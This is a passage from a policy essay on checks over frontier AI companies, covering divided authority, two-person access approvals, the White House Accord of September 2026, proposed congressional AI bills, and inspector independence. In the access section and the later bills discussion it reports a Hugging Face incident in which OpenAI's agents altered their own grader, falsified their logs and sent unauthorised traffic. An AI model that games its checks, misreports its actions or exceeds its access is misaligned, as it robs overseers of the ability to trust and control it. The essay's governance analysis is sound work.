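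Only indirect evidence supports the proposal. It lists fifty older mechanisms, from referees to stock exchange halts, and reports that almost all began as a single rule. But the fifty were chosen as illustrations, so the list can't show how often such rules fail. Three of its four authors also work on tools for reviewing decisions, as they disclose.

### Dividing the work and the access

A company could also split the jobs of building a model, checking it and approving its release among people who don't depend on one another. Pirates similarly let the captain command in battle and the quartermaster control the food. NASA has a separate team, with its own managers and budget, check software that could endanger astronauts. The Boeing 737 MAX is a warning about merging these jobs. The American regulator let Boeing check its own aircraft, and 346 people died in two crashes.

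AI companies have only partly taken decisions away from their executives, and at OpenAI, Altman or a stand-in still gives final approval. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Shared Code* suggests giving some decisions to people other than executives. An outside organisation could hold a "golden share", which gives no everyday control but lets its holder block specified breaches of the company's mission. Workers and members of the public could also have seats on the board, as workers do in Germany. *Shared Code* notes that employees may lack the necessary information and may put the value of their stock ahead of the public interest. Members of the public would not have that conflict of interest, but they would probably be even less informed.

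Access to the strongest systems also needs to be divided, because an executive with sole access might not need anyone else's cooperation. A company could require two people from different departments to approve certain uses, such as removing a model's safety training, and send a record of each use to its inspectors. The system that monitors the AI would have to write that record, because in the Hugging Face incident OpenAI's agents altered the program that graded them and falsified their own logs. For the same reason, a testing team that relies on copies of the model it is testing isn't really separate from the model's developers.

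Divided authority slows decisions, and each team may assume that another has caught a problem. Companies can limit both risks by requiring a second approval only for a few dangerous actions and making one person responsible for each of those actions. A harder problem is that the teams may have no real independence if the chief executive controls the careers of all three team heads, as the kibbutz federation heads controlled managers' careers.

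### What the law could compel

A company can withdraw from any of these arrangements when it becomes inconvenient. The White House Accord of September 2026 is also voluntary. Its six signatories have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, as Reuters reports in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls aren't due until 31 January 2027, so the companies may choose their auditors before anyone has decided what controls the auditors should expect to find.

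Members of Congress have made three stronger proposals, which the AI policy publication Transformer compares in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. The table shows where each proposal stood in early December 2026.

| Measure | Status | What it could compel |
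|---|---|---|
| White House Accord | Signed, voluntary | Nothing, though a company that missed a deadline would have to explain itself |
| FRONTIER Act (Representative Lori Trahan) | Proposed | Evaluations and a block on dangerous models, but no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Proposed | The same, plus government approval before the release of an advanced model |
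| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Evaluations and blocks, government evaluators inside companies, liability for harm that AI does to third parties unintentionally, and limits on how fast capabilities grow |

Approval before release would not by itself have prevented the Hugging Face attack, because OpenAI was still testing the agents internally. OpenAI's engineers saw some of the unauthorised traffic in May but didn't understand its significance until an audit in July. Government evaluators inside the company might have noticed something earlier. The SAFE AI Act would therefore cover more of the danger, but most of its measures would not start for 18 months.

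It took courts to remove the leaders of Synanon and Biosphere 2, which supports giving outsiders legal force. The strongest objection is that the Commerce Department answers to the president, and a power to block models could help a president force a company into an alliance. This is a particular concern if the most likely route to extreme power is through a head of government, as nonplus estimates. A law could reduce the danger by letting companies appeal to a court and by requiring that evaluators' findings go to Congress as well as the regulator. Leaving the companies alone would avoid the danger but make outsiders depend on the companies' goodwill.

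Anthropic itself has asked for some legal limits. According to White, Amodei published five principles for AI safety legislation in early December, including a speed limit on self-improving AI.

### Leaks, delay, capture and rivals

Any inspector could leak a secret or have a laptop stolen, so Anthropic's fear of helping rivals is reasonable. But the company could also cite that fear to justify redacting almost anything. As a compromise, a second inspector, chosen by a court or legislature, could read the evidence the company redacted in a secure room and say publicly whether it supports the first inspector's conclusions.

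Checks also take time, and AI is shortening the time available. If Anthropic's models were improving twice as fast as before, they advanced as much during METR's 11 weeks as they once would have in about five months. Companies may add to the delay. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI wants time to fix problems before evaluators publish them. That makes sense for a security flaw that criminals could use, but less so for a finding that executives ignored a warning. A fixed limit on the delay would stop a company from using security flaws as a reason to hold back findings about its executives.

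Inspectors may come to depend on the companies they inspect. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic pays the consulting firm Accenture to embed evaluators, though Anthropic says pooled or government money would be better. OpenAI reportedly considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, but Goodfire declined. Paying inspectors from a common fund would end their dependence on direct payments from the companies they inspect. Requiring them to wait before joining one of those companies would make a future job there less tempting, but might deter the few people with the right skills.

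A company that lets others halt its work may lose ground to a rival that doesn't. Rosenbacke and colleagues answer that companies can start by publishing who holds which power, which gives away no technical secrets and doesn't require anyone to slow down. The power to halt work would take effect only once an agreed number of companies had signed up, as some treaties do. This would protect the first company to sign, but it wouldn't protect the group against a developer that never joined. An American law also wouldn't bind a Chinese laboratory. Still, in 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to let each other inspect their missile sites, even though each had far more to fear from the other than one AI company has from its competitors.
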